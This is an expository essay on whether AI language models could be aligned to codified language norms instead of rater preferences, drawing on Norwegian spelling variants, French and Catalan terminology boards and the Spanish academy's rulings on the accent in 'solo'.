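# Aligning AI models to codified norms instead of individual preferences

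## Preferences, usage and codified norms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. Companies train these models further to make chat assistants and writing tools, and alignment is the part of that work concerned with how the system ought to behave. The *alignment target* is the standard that developers train and judge the behaviour against. The usual target has been human *preference*, meaning what a person chooses or rates higher when shown alternatives. People choose between two answers, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

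For some questions, an institution has already written down an answer. For example, a language council has set the spelling of a word, or a terminology board has chosen the recommended name for a machine part. A *codified norm* is a rule or list of accepted forms that an institution has adopted and published. Models could be aligned to such norms instead of individual preferences. Can a model learn to follow a codified norm even when the people who rate its answers prefer something else, or when most writers do something else? Who decides which norm it should follow? How much of what holds for spelling also holds for law, medicine and ethics?

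Norwegian is an unusually clear example of the problem. Its spelling norm often allows two or more equally correct forms of a word. Språkrådet, the state language council that manages the norm, now tests writing software from Microsoft, Apple and Google against it.

### Training on preferences

The best-known form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a model that already writes fluently. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.

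Nobody can rate every answer the model will give, so the developers next fit a second model, the *reward model*, to the recorded choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a number, the reward. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, because reward models score text poorly when it is unlike anything the raters saw. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, makes the same assumptions about how people choose but adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

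That account is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r(a) and r(b) for the rewards of answers a and b. Then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. If a's reward is one unit higher, raters should choose a about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is three units higher, about 95 per cent. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

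The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the field's most common model of imperfect choice. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The parameter β represents the chooser's reliability. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the chooser becomes more likely to take the best option. When β is 1 and there are only two options, a and b, the probability of choosing a is exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

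The assumption is that a single number, the reward, captures everything about an answer that matters to the choice, and that people choose the answer with the higher reward except by chance, with fewer exceptions as the gap widens. Adding ten to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so rewards have meaning only relative to one another, and no level of reward marks an answer as correct. By contrast, a spelling is right or wrong under a norm regardless of the competing answer.

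Pooling raters also hides disagreement. If half of them love a form and half detest it, that form and its rival get equal fitted scores, just as they would if everyone had chosen at random. The formula also doesn't account for reasons, so a rater who picks an answer for its clear explanation and one who picks it for a familiar spelling produce the same data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that applied alignment work in this way conflates judgements about a specific norm with overall preference. Their objection is part of a wider philosophical case against using preferences as the alignment target.

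### Hoppa and hoppet

Norwegian has two official written standards: bokmål, which most people write, and nynorsk. In bokmål the past tense of *hoppe*, "to jump", can be either *hoppa* or *hoppet*, with no difference in meaning. Both forms exist because bokmål grew out of written Danish and official reforms between 1917 and 1981 tried to bring it closer to nynorsk, partly by admitting new forms. According to Språkrådet's guidelines for setting the norm, *Retningslinjer for normering av bokmål og nynorsk* (2025), this policy led to more variation than modern written languages usually have.

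The codified norm today gives -a and -et equal status in verbs of this type. Riksmålsforbundet, an association that promotes the traditional forms, confirms this in its grammar section *3.2 Verbets bøyning*. Tor Guttu, who edits a dictionary of the more traditional variety called riksmål, dates the ministry's acceptance of -a as a secondary form to 1917 and the full freedom of choice to 1938. The dictionaries print both forms. Bokmålsordboka's entry for *jumpe*, a borrowed verb that also means "to jump", lists *jumpa* and *jumpet* side by side, with no sign that either is better.

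*Usage* is what writers actually do, measured by frequency. Helset (2024), in *Tilhøvet mellom fastsette og operative normer i bokmål*, counted competing forms in 452 edited texts from 1985 to 2013, nearly 25 million words in all. *Hoppet* occurs 498 times and *hoppa* 7 times, or 1.4 per cent. In all fourteen verbs of this type that he tabulated, the -et form accounts for more than 94 per cent. Nobody could infer these proportions from the norm, since *bein* and *ben*, two spellings of the word for "leg" or "bone", have also had equal status since 1981 but split 44 to 56.

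Helset points out that newspapers and publishers often have house rules and correction programs that allow fewer forms than the official norm, so his figures are a better guide to what gets published than to what the writers would choose for themselves. Språkrådet adds that writers now produce very few texts without spelling checkers, autocorrection and similar tools, and that these make the choice of forms more uniform than it would otherwise be. The usage recorded in a corpus is therefore partly a result of the software writers use.

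Preference is distinct from both usage and codified norms. When a reader asks whether both endings are allowed, Guttu replies that they are, recommends checking an official word list before using an -a form, and adds that luckily one does not have to use them. He reports the norm correctly but dislikes the form. Suppose a rater with the same taste compares two stories that differ only in this one word. The rater picks *hoppet*, which is legitimate because the question was which story is better. The reward model then learns to score *hoppa* lower, and the language model learns to avoid it, even though no one has claimed that it is an error.

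Språkrådet distinguishes internalised norms, which people absorb without noticing and experience as a feel for the language, from codified norms, which they mostly learn through teaching. The council hopes that people will in time internalise the codified norm. But raters who are asked which of two texts reads better can hardly avoid judging by feel, however much of the codified norm they have internalised.

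The forms people prefer can differ from the forms they write. Fjermestad (2024), in *Nynorskbrukarar si oppfatning og handtering av valfri samsvarsbøying av svake partisipp*, found such a difference in nynorsk, where a writer may make certain participles agree with the subject or leave them unchanged. "The cabin is built" can therefore be *hytta er bygd* (agreeing) or *hytta er bygt* (unchanged). She asked 139 nynorsk users to rate sentences from 1 to 7 by how usual or acceptable they found them, and searched a corpus of about 100 million words for the same constructions. The respondents accepted the agreeing form more readily, but published writers used the unchanged form somewhat more often.

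The result is only suggestive, because Fjermestad recruited the respondents through Facebook pages of associations that promote nynorsk, so they care more than most people about how it looks, and the instructions used "usual" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Of the 139 respondents, 107 reported a western dialect. Most western dialects lack the agreement, so one would expect these respondents to have the opposite preference.

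Public debate about spelling mixes preferences, usage and codified norms. When Helset's counts appeared, Riksmålsforbundet published a piece by Guttu that welcomed them and urged the council to keep moving toward the traditional forms. Helset also thinks his findings support moving the norm that way. This is a reasonable argument for changing the norm, but *hoppa* remains as correct as *hoppet* until the council accepts it.

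### Four relations between a form and its norm

At any given place in a text, a form stands in one of four relations to the norm that applies there.

| Relation | What the norm does | Example in bokmål |
|---|---|---|
| Required | accepts this form and no other | *svarte*, "answered" |
| Permitted among others | accepts this form and at least one more, as equals | *hoppa* and *hoppet* |
| Rejected | accepts some other form here, and not this one | *svara*, for "answered" |
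| Not covered | fixes no form here | the choice between *hoppet* and *jumpet* |

The relation depends on more than the letters, even in the first three rows, which look obvious. *Svara* was an accepted past tense until 2005, when a reform removed the -a option from twelve verbs, including, according to Guttu, *svare* ("answer") and *bake* ("bake"). That decision alone changed the status of *svara*. The relation also depends on the written standard. In nynorsk, *hoppa* is the required past tense, and *hoppet* is a bokmål form that doesn't belong in the text.

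A *permitted variant* is one of several forms that a codified norm accepts as equally correct, even if it is rare. According to Språkrådet's report on writing programs, *Test av skriveprogrammer på norsk* (2026), a spelling checker must not mark any form that the norm accepts, including unusual ones. Språkrådet suspects that checkers favour frequent forms and so push the written language toward uniformity. It gives the example of a program that changes *hoppa* to *hoppet*. *Narrowing* is the loss of rare but permitted variants through a system's bias toward frequent ones. It is easy to overlook because each correction replaces one correct word with another.

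Bokmål writers may combine permitted forms freely, as Helset notes, so they may write *hoppa* in one line and *kastet* ("threw") in the next. Nynorsk infinitives may end in -a or -e, but Språkrådet treats inconsistent use of the two within a text as a breach of the spelling norm. A checker that examines words one at a time cannot find this kind of error, because each word is permitted on its own.

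People most often misread the fourth relation. The bokmål norm fixes how to spell and inflect words, but apart from a small stock of function words, it does not fix which words belong to the language. Språkrådet explains that the norm does not exclude a word because it is missing from the official lists; the word just has no official spelling or inflection yet. Norwegians also constantly build new compounds, and Språkrådet rules explicitly on very few of them. A compound is acceptable as long as each of its parts follows the norm. So a program that underlines every word it cannot find wrongly treats words the norm does not cover as if the norm rejected them.

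Technical terms need a finer scale, on which specialists in the field decide whether to recommend, permit or advise against each term. Språkrådet says its own views on that choice have no normative force. It can only settle how each term is spelled and inflected. A term can therefore have an official spelling even though experts in the field advise against using it.

A single preference score captures none of these distinctions. A popular error may score higher than a permitted but unpopular variant, and a new word may receive any score.

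### Language as a test case

Official spelling is a more modest subject than medical ethics, which makes it a useful example. The norm is public, and anyone can look it up in the two standard dictionaries, which show the spelling and inflection currently in force, as Universitetet i Bergen's *Om ordbøkene* (2021) explains. The norm also changes over time. Bokmål was reformed in 1907, 1917, 1938, 1959, 1981 and 2005, and smaller changes continue. Språkrådet (2026) has opened a public consultation on further changes, including whether to write *tics* or *tiks*. One can therefore ask which version of the norm a model follows.

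The norm can also be checked in a way that helpfulness or good judgement cannot. Two people who disagree about whether it permits *hoppa* can settle the question by looking in the dictionary. There is no deeper fact about the correct past tense of *hoppe* that the council might have missed. Researchers can therefore study whether a system follows a norm without first settling whether the norm is true, a question that soon becomes unavoidable in medicine.

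Departures from codified norms are common enough to study. Norwegian law requires schools to use writing programs that follow official spelling, but when Språkrådet, the Norwegian language council, tested the spelling and grammar checkers in seven products in early 2026, it judged that none met the requirement. People can also be unaware of the norm. A contributor to Riksmålsforbundet recalls a parents' meeting, five years after the 2005 reform, where it emerged that neither the Norwegian teacher nor the head teacher had heard of the reform. The school was still using word lists from the 1990s.

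This clarity comes with a narrow scope. According to Språkrådet, official norm-setting in Norway deals mainly with spelling and inflection, less with syntax and vocabulary, and least of all with what words mean. A text can therefore follow the norms fully and still be false, rude or useless to the person who asked.

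## How language academies and terminology boards make a norm

Språkrådet decides how Norwegians spell and inflect a technical term, but it leaves the choice of term to specialists. In several other countries, an official body also chooses the term. A *terminology board* chooses or coins the recommended term for a technical concept. A *language academy* publishes the dictionary, spelling or grammar that people treat as the standard of a language, and state councils such as Språkrådet count as academies here. Both kinds of body collect evidence, argue about it under stated criteria and publish a decision, rather than asking people which of two forms they like better.

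### Haugen's four stages

In *Dialect, Language, Nation*, the linguist Einar Haugen (1966) identified four steps from dialect to standard, a scheme that historians of standard languages still use. Selection is the choice of one variety as the model. Codification fixes its form in spelling rules, grammars and dictionaries. Elaboration extends its functions until people can use it for statutes and chemistry as well as conversation. Acceptance means that some group, even a small but influential one, uses it.

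Selection is the most political of these. Haugen pointed out that choosing one group's speech gives that group prestige and an advantage in gaining power. Lane, Costa and De Korne, in *Standardizing Minority Languages*, add that speakers of a minority language can be stigmatized twice, because their language ranks below the national one and their own way of speaking it falls short of the new standard. Where no existing dialect will do, planners can construct a norm. According to Haugen, they can reconstruct a common ancestor of the dialects, go back to older writings, or combine the most widely used forms. These methods may well produce different norms.

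Haugen described the ideal goal of codification as "minimal variation in form". Under this ideal, each word has one spelling and each meaning has one word, so differences in language can never cause a misunderstanding. Bokmål falls well short of this because it accepts both *hoppa* and *hoppet*, yet its rule about the two endings is explicit. Explicitness and uniformity are therefore separate properties, which Haugen's definition fails to distinguish. *Dialect, language, nation* (Joseph, Rutten and Vosters, 2020) reviews the work of James and Lesley Milroy, who treated the demand for uniformity as an ideology, an "intolerance of optional variability in language". The distinction matters for an alignment target because a model that always wrote *hoppet* would come closer to Haugen's ideal but would also narrow what the Norwegian norm permits.

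Spelling councils mostly codify, while terminology boards mostly elaborate, supplying words for things the language has not needed to name before. AI is a busy field for them. DGLFLF's *50 termes clés de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a booklet from the French culture ministry's language office, includes terms dating back to 1998, when *calcul intensif* ("intensive computing") appeared, but more than half are from the 2020s.

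A language board cannot make people accept a norm. Haugen later replaced the term *acceptance* with *propagation* and then with *implementation*, which describe what an institution does to spread a norm. Joseph and colleagues object that his whole scheme assumes norms spread from the top down. They cite research on sixteenth-century German, whose spelling became more uniform through technical changes in printing more than through debate about correctness. Autocorrect may now be having a similar effect on Norwegian.

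### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Danish Language Council, founded in 1955, is a state research institution under the Ministry of Culture. Its staff read newspapers, magazines, books and social media, and they store new words with quotations in a database that grows by two or three thousand words and examples a year. The public also asks the council about 6,000 questions a year, many of them about points where the norm is changing. The database and the questions are evidence of usage, but the council says that a word's presence in the database does not mean it has approved the word.

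The Danish council approves spellings by including them in the official spelling dictionary, *Retskrivningsordbogen*, and must weigh two principles when it does so. The principle of tradition keeps spellings as they are, following guidelines from an executive order of 1892 and the council's own dictionaries since 1955. The principle of usage allows a spelling to change to reflect the written norms of competent language users. To apply this second principle, the council must first judge whose writing should count, whereas a corpus count treats every writer alike.

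The council's research institute edits the dictionary in consultation with subcommittees of a 40-member board of representatives. The members serve four-year terms and come from ministries, universities, broadcasters and the unions of teachers, journalists, writers and actors, among others. The council can make minor spelling changes by itself, but it needs authorisation from the ministries of culture and education for changes "of a fundamental character".

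The Real Academia Española, founded in Madrid in 1713, is more independent of government, and its members elect their own successors. It prepares the Spanish dictionary, grammar and spelling rules with 22 sister academies, most of them in the Americas. A rule therefore has to suit many countries. The academies cannot penalise a writer who ignores it.

France divides the work of naming new concepts among several bodies, as the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française's *Rapport annuel d'activité en 2024* (2025) describes. Nearly 400 unpaid specialists propose terms, working in 19 expert groups for fields such as computing, nuclear energy and sport. The commission examines the terms, and the Académie française has to consent to them. The commission has 19 members. The prime minister appoints its president, the culture minister appoints twelve others, and six sit by virtue of their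 office, including the permanent secretary of the Académie française and the head of AFNOR, the national standards organisation.

TERMCAT, the Catalan terminology centre, describes its Supervisory Council as the body officially in charge of standardising Catalan terms (TERMCAT, 2023). These include everyday terms such as *galeta de tercers*, "third-party cookie". According to TERMCAT's *Neoloteca*, a dictionary of more than 10,000 standardised terms, the council weighs linguistic, terminological and social criteria as well as expert opinion. Specialists also take part in the drafting. TERMCAT's *Terminologia de la intel·ligència artificial* (2025) lists a coordinator, a terminologist responsible for standardisation and a group of technical advisers, and names a public AI research institute as a partner.

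### How *chemsex* became *sexualité sous drogues*

The English word *chemsex* means taking drugs for sex. Commission d’enrichissement de la langue française documents how the French system arrived at an equivalent and what each body contributed.

An expert group first decides whether a concept deserves a name. It looks for new notions that are likely to spread beyond specialists, especially those that have only an English name. The group for international relations dropped *heavy metal diplomacy* because specialists did not know the phrase, few texts contained it and it looked like a passing fashion. Experts did take on *chemsex*, which was a topical matter in the field of addiction.

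The experts then look for a French term that meets five criteria. It must be necessary or timely, relevant, clear in relation to its definition, consistent with terms the commission has already published, and well formed by the rules of French word-building and syntax. University research teams supply existing definitions, examples from specialised texts and dated counts of the competing words. The experts can also ask their counterparts in Quebec, the rest of Canada, Belgium and Switzerland. The culture ministry's language office can pass questions to TERMCAT and a network for the Romance languages.

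The commission considers how often a term is used, but does not always choose the most common one. For the English *greening*, the experts proposed *environnementalisation*, but members of the commission preferred *verdissement*, partly because many writers already used it. In another case, the commission went against established usage. Nuclear engineers speak of *émission d'UF6* when they feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a piece of equipment, but the commission recommended *alimentation en UF6*, "supply of UF6", because the equipment takes the gas in and does not emit any.

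The first proposal for *chemsex* was *sexualité chimique*, "chemical sexuality". The expert group sends the commission a list of up to about thirty terms. A small working group reviews the list and raises difficulties before the full commission discusses it with the chair of the expert group. After this first examination, the list goes to the Académie française. The Académie judged *sexualité chimique* too broad and suggested *sexualité sous drogue*, "sexuality on drugs", with the abbreviation SSD. The experts accepted the phrase but changed *drogue* to the plural *drogues*.

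In the normal procedure, the commission then examines the experts' reply, adopts the terms a second time and returns them to the Académie. The commission can publish the terms in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette, only if the Académie consents and the minister responsible for the field then raises no objection within a month. The decree that governs the system sets no voting rule, and the commission says it decides by consensus.

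Under the decree, the Académie is taken to consent to a new term if it does not reply within four months. Its silence does not count as consent to changing a term already on the list, so adding a term is slightly easier than revising one.

One list of culture and media terms took just over five months to go from the commission to publication. The commission received it on 6 September 2023 and examined it two weeks later. The Académie had the list from 9 October to 6 November, and the experts answered its comments within days. The commission examined the list again on 6 December, the Académie replied on 20 December, the minister received it on 5 January, and the *Journal officiel* printed it on 14 February 2024. The process took an average of seven and a half months in 2024, down from twelve in 2021. The Chinese system may be slower, since *LLM-BT-Terms* (Weigang and Brom, 2025) reports that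 expert review alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. The paper proposes using language models to find candidate translations for experts to check.

The Académie gave a reason for objecting to *sexualité chimique*. The experts could use that reason to work out what a better candidate would look like, and it would help anyone who had to name a similar concept later. A preference for the second phrase, recorded on its own, would not have included the reason.

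### What a term record contains

This work produces a short record with fixed fields. The commission's guide for its experts includes a sample record for a radio tag, a chip that shops and farmers use to track goods and animals.

| Field | Content in the model record |
|---|---|
| Term | *radio-identifiant*, masculine noun |
| Abbreviation | RID |
| Domain | telecommunications / radio communications |
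| Synonym | *radio-étiquette*, feminine noun |
| Definition | electronic device, on a person, animal, vehicle or object, that transmits stored information by radio to a reader that queries it |
| Note | the device makes it possible to identify and track things at a distance |
| See also | active and passive radio tags; radio identification |
| Foreign equivalent | *radio frequency identification tag*, *RFID tag* |
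| Warning | this publication replaces that of *étiquette radio* in the *Journal officiel* of an earlier date |

The definition has to be a single sentence that could, in principle, replace the term in a text, so it both explains the term and lets readers test whether it fits a given passage. The domain limits where the recommendation applies. *Formation académique* has two numbered entries, and only one corresponds to the English *formal training*. The date and the warning show whether an older recommendation is still in force.

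A program can read most of these fields directly, but a term's status is harder to extract because the record has no single field for it. The headword is the recommended term, and a synonym is a permitted variant. Some English words, such as *prospect* for a potential client, appear as accepted equivalents. But the commission puts its rejections in the note, in ordinary prose, where it advises, for example, against *wokisme* in favour of *culture de la déconstruction* and *culture de l'éveil*. Software that extracted only headwords and synonyms would miss the discouraged terms.

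A Danish spelling entry is simpler. *Retskrivningsordbogen* covers about 64,000 words, gives their spelling and inflection, and rarely defines them. The Danish Language Council provides free word lists with every inflected form and its part of speech, and developers may build them into any language product except a stand-alone spelling dictionary. A program can check whether a Danish word form exists in the norm by matching its letters against these lists.

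That method doesn't work for terms, because a term record starts with a concept and gives the word for it. The French for a *transformer* is *transformeur* if the writer means the type of neural network behind most language models, and *transformateur* if the writer means the electrical device. Both words are correct French, so a program has to work out which concept the writer means before it can apply the norm. Conformity to a terminology norm therefore depends on interpretation, which is often not true of a spelling norm. Language models are much better at this interpretation than older spelling checkers, which is one reason to think that terminology could serve as an alignment target at all.

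### What the norms leave open

Terminology boards often recommend more than one term for the same concept. TERMCAT's *Intel·ligència artificial*, a chart of AI vocabulary, gives both *algorisme* and *algoritme* for "algorithm". The French commission removes synonyms it considers useless competition, so it dropped *e-carburant* and kept *électrocarburant* for synthetic fuel. But it accepts both *vaccin multivalent* and *vaccin polyvalent*. After *mêlée spontanée* became the usual term for a ruck among rugby players and in the rules of the game, the commission made it the main term and kept the older *mêlée ouverte* as a synonym.

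Sometimes it doesn't choose a single replacement. In its recommendation on *flyer*, it reminds writers that French already has *feuillet*, *dépliant*, *prospectus*, *tract* and several more, and advises them to pick the one that suits the document. A system that replaced every *flyer* with *prospectus* would produce correct French words but defeat the purpose of the recommendation.

The boards also cover only a small part of the language. The French guide excludes everyday vocabulary and specialised terms that have long been in use. The commission published 228 terms in 2024, 14 of them for AI concepts, so here too a word's absence does not mean that the board rejected it. Coverage also differs between boards. Of 173 concepts that the French system published that year, 104 had no entry in the *Grand dictionnaire terminologique*, the database of Quebec's language office, the Office québécois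 de la langue française.

The Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française found that the two databases had no French term in common for 62 per cent of the concepts they both covered. It also compared its choices with those in Termium, the database of Canada's federal translation bureau.

| English | France | Quebec | Canada (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *prompt* | *instruction générative* | *requête* | *requête* |
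| *safe space* | *espace de confiance* | *espace sûr*, *espace sécuritaire* | *espace sûr*, *espace sécuritaire* |
| *dark kitchen* | *traiteur tout en ligne* | *cuisine fantôme* | *restaurant virtuel* |
| *gig economy* | *travail à la tâche* | *économie à la demande* and others | *économie à la demande*, *économie de petits boulots* |

These differences are not contradictions as long as each norm applies only within its *scope*, meaning the territory, setting and kind of text it is meant to cover. The commission attributes them to differences in culture and linguistic intuition between countries. A model therefore needs to know which country a text is for, because "French" alone does not specify which norm to follow.

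Conflicts within one territory are harder to resolve. In May 2023 TERMCAT discussed *apunt* as a Catalan word for *prompt*, according to a message that Ferrer (2023) forwarded to volunteer Catalan software translators in *Apunt sobre "prompt"*. In October TERMCAT (2023) included *apunt* in an interactive chart of basic AI terms. Its other AI chart, which is undated, gives *petició* and *indicació* instead, so a reader could not tell from the charts alone which one was current. In chemistry, two international standards use *effet matrice* for the influence of a sample's composition on a measurement, while the French commission recommends *effet de matrice* because it always keeps the preposition. The commission sees no problem with the difference, since the standards serve specialists and its own lists serve the general public.

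It can be unclear which institution is responsible for a rule. In 2016 the French press reported that schools were about to apply a "spelling reform", and many people assumed that it came from the Académie. The Académie française (2016) replied that a separate council for the French language had drawn up the text, which had appeared among the administrative documents of the *Journal officiel* in December 1990. Official lists may also mix rules with advice on style. The French education ministry's site Éduscol (2025) has a list by the ministry's terminology official that gives *courriel* as the replacement for *e-mail*, and *ou* as the replacement for *et/ou* ("and/or"). A developer who gave this list to a model as a set of norms would give both entries the same weight.

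Most of these norms bind only part of the population. In Denmark, public institutions and schools must use the official spelling, though the council observes that nearly everyone else follows it too. French law once aimed to bind private persons and broadcasters as well. According to the Ministère de la Culture, the Constitutional Council ruled that the state could require itself to use certain terms but could not impose them on others, citing the free expression article of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. The government then set up the present system by decree in 1996, giving the state a smaller role and the Académie a larger one.

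Under that decree, ministers and state services have to use the published terms instead of foreign equivalents in their decrees, circulars and correspondence. Article 5 of the *Loi du 4 août 1994 emploi de la langue française* extends the duty to contracts with public bodies and with private companies that carry out a public service. A civil servant therefore may not write *prompt* in a ministerial circular, but a journalist may use the word in an article. An assistant that drafts text for both would need to apply the rule only to the civil servant's text.

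## When what people prefer differs from the official standard

French civil servants have to write *instruction générative* in ministerial circulars, but they and their readers may think *prompt* is the better word. A model trained on their ratings of drafts would then learn to write *prompt*. That is a failure only if the official term should take priority over their ratings, at least in circulars. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provide much of the argument that it should, but not all of it.

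### The case against preferences as a target

They call the dominant approach to alignment *preferentist* and break it down into four theses:

1. People act more or less so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and developers should design and judge AI systems by that standard.
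3. A system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. A system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

These form a loose cluster of views, and most alignment methods assume at least two of them. The fourth has a mathematical argument behind it, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person ranks risky options by expected utility, that the AI system does too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely. Suppose also that whenever all the people prefer one option, the system prefers it. Then the system's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of theirs:

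U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

This sum has no separate term for correctness, so correctness counts only as far as people care about it. If 90 of 100 equally weighted Norwegian readers each gain one unit from *hoppet* and the other ten each gain one unit from *hoppa*, the totals are 90 and 10. A system that maximises the sum therefore writes *hoppet* every time, although the norm accepts both forms and ten readers prefer *hoppa*.

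Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions behind the theorem, because people often cannot rank two options and there is no agreed way to compare one person's gain with another's. Their deeper objection is that people form preferences from more basic values, norms and reasons, and revise them as they learn or as their circumstances change. Expected utility theory covers how to satisfy a preference but not whether the preference is a good one. On this view, preferences are useful evidence of what matters to people, but a system should not treat them as the final target.

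The paper also points out that developers usually ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions or how harmful it is, and rarely what they would like for themselves. It calls the raters' responses "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, which measure an output against a particular standard. So current training already aims at norms for a role, even though developers describe it as learning preferences.

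Ratings given for one purpose can mislead developers who use them for another. In their example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting the answers is a good way to learn what people enjoy, but a misleading way to decide what the model ought to do. A veto for copyright holders might be fairer. The same problem arises when developers treat a rater's choice between two stories as a judgment on *hoppa*. Raters may be the best available source on helpfulness, but the dictionary is a better source on spelling, so this objection to ratings has more force for codified norms than for most of what developers measure.

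Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. For instance, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and considers others who might be harmed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a limited set of constraints to be easier to learn than everyone's preferences, and easier for the public to debate.

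### From agreement to an institution

This argument supports standards that the affected people have agreed on, but it does not extend to standards that an institution has codified. Norwegian writers never agreed to give up *svara*, which stopped being an accepted form under the norm in 2005.

One way to try to close the gap is to give the people affected a say in setting the standard. The Danish council's board does this for some of the affected groups. The Spanish academy, which elects its own members, has a weaker link to ordinary writers. It does consult other academies, but their agreement doesn't show that ordinary writers agree. *Sobre la tilde en solo y en los demostrativos* (Gutiérrez Ordóñez, 2016) reports that the academy asked for the other academies' views before it revised its accent rules in the 1950s, and that five replied.

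Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a weaker condition. Where real negotiation would be impractical, a system could follow the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. This works fairly well for spelling. Writers and readers benefit from a common system, and few would want to bargain over every word. They would plausibly agree to let an organization settle the details and then put up with decisions they dislike.

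The benefit of having a common word is a weaker argument for official French terms that replace English ones. If French speakers already say *scanner* and understand each other, that benefit favours *scanner*. The case for the official alternative, *numériseur*, needs another reason, perhaps that people who don't know English should be able to work out what a word means, or that French should keep its ability to name new things. French speakers disagree about how much these aims matter, so nobody can assume they would all agree to the replacement.

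People can also produce a glossary by rating, with no institution involved. In *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024) built one of about 5,000 AI terms in five languages. They collected ten translations of each term from crowd workers who specialised in AI and were fluent in English and the target language. GPT-4o, a language model, then chose among these and a machine translation. Other workers compared its choices with those of a method that used the majority translation where one existed. In 30 per cent of the French ratings, workers preferred GPT-4o's choice, in 19 per cent they preferred the other method's, and in 49 per cent they rated both as good.

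This glossary may reflect the views of people who work in AI more directly than a government commission's list does. But no one has committed to using it, and the ratings do not record why a translation lost. A term can therefore be agreed on without being codified, or the reverse. Arguing from one to the other requires a further premise, either that the institution has authority over this kind of text or that following its norm serves the writer.

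Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give a reason to limit where the norm applies. They see no great loss if each party uses a system aligned with its own goals, where the system's behaviour hardly affects anyone else. This covers a message to a friend but not an exam or a public notice, because other people have to mark it or rely on it.

### What can be said for preferences

The autonomy objection is that people should be able to choose their own words. Berthele (2015), in *Googling Toubon*, argues that Western states can impose terms only in highly regulated domains, such as central government texts, and that doing so elsewhere conflicts with fundamental rights and freedoms. Unlike a state's rules, a writing assistant can be switched off by its users. But an assistant that quietly replaced *email* with *courriel* in millions of private messages would bring about a change that French law is not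 allowed to require.

This is a good reason to respect the writer's own choice, but a poor reason to train on pooled ratings, which reflect strangers' tastes. For example, the language council permits Norwegians to write *hoppa*, but the average rater might mark it down.

People also know what they are writing for. A novelist may want a character to misspell a word, and a nurse may choose the word a patient knows over the approved one. No terminology board can foresee every purpose. OnCuba News' *Regresa la tilde al adverbio solo* quotes a similar point about accents from the novelist Arturo Pérez-Reverte, a member of the Spanish academy, who wrote that theory is one thing and hitting the keys every day is another. But people don't always know what will serve their purpose. A student may know exactly what an essay should say and still not know which spellings will lose marks.

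Finally, institutions make mistakes, and a user who ignores a badly reasoned ruling may have better judgement than the council that issued it. The long dispute over one Spanish accent mark shows several kinds of institutional error, and what they do and do not justify.

### The accent on *solo*

In Spanish, *solo* can be an adjective meaning "alone" or an adverb meaning "only". *Pedro estuvo solo en el café una hora* can mean that Pedro spent an hour alone in the café, or that he was there for only an hour. Writing the adverb with an accent, *sólo*, makes clear that the second meaning is intended.

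Spanish uses accents to tell apart some words that are otherwise spelled the same. Originally, it did so only when one word was stressed and the other was not, as with *él* ("he") and *el* ("the"). Gutiérrez Ordóñez, who is responsible for the academy's spelling rules, argues that *solo* never fitted this principle because it is stressed both when it means "alone" and when it means "only". The academy's grammar of 1880 noted the accent only as a custom. In 1951 the academician Julio Casares recognised the problem but proposed making the accent obligatory because he thought ambiguous sentences were frequent.

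| Year | Status of the accent on the adverb |
|---|---|
| 1880 | customary |
| 1952 | obligatory under new rules, which stayed optional until the next grammar |
| 1959 | allowed where it prevents ambiguity |
| 1999 | required where the writer sees a risk of ambiguity |
| 2010 | unnecessary, even in ambiguous sentences |
| 2023 | optional where the writer judges that there is a risk of ambiguity |

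The change between 1952 and 1959 came after a congress of the Spanish-language academies discussed the new rules in Madrid in April 1956 but did not settle the matter. The academy then consulted the other academies and made its revised rules binding from 1 January 1959.

Some of the academy's mistakes were about facts. In 1870 it introduced a similar accent for words such as *éste* ("this one") because it believed that the adjective *este* ("this") was unstressed. The phonetician Tomás Navarro Tomás reported in 1925 that speakers normally stress both. The academy also misdescribed its own rule. Its draft grammar of 1973 cited the rules of 1959 when it presented the accent on *sólo* as generally optional, but those rules allowed the accent only to prevent ambiguity. The academy had said that the draft had no normative force, but according to Gutiérrez Ordóñez it returned to the draft's approach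 in its official spelling rules of 1999.

A rule still applies when the reason given for it is false. While the accent on *éste* was obligatory, a writer who left it out departed from the norm, even if their phonetic argument was sound. The false reason was grounds for changing the rule. Preference ratings would not have exposed the error, because people would probably have favoured the spelling they had learned at school. Navarro Tomás found the error by listening to how people pronounced the words.

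The 2010 decision met open resistance. OnCuba News, which describes it as the elimination of the accent, names Pérez-Reverte, Antonio Muñoz Molina and Mario Vargas Llosa among its critics. Pérez-Reverte recommended using the accent where it was needed for clarity. Diario La Región's *La RAE cerró el debate del acento en solo* (2023) reports that the academy was also divided, with those responsible for spelling wanting to drop the accent and the writers wanting to keep it.

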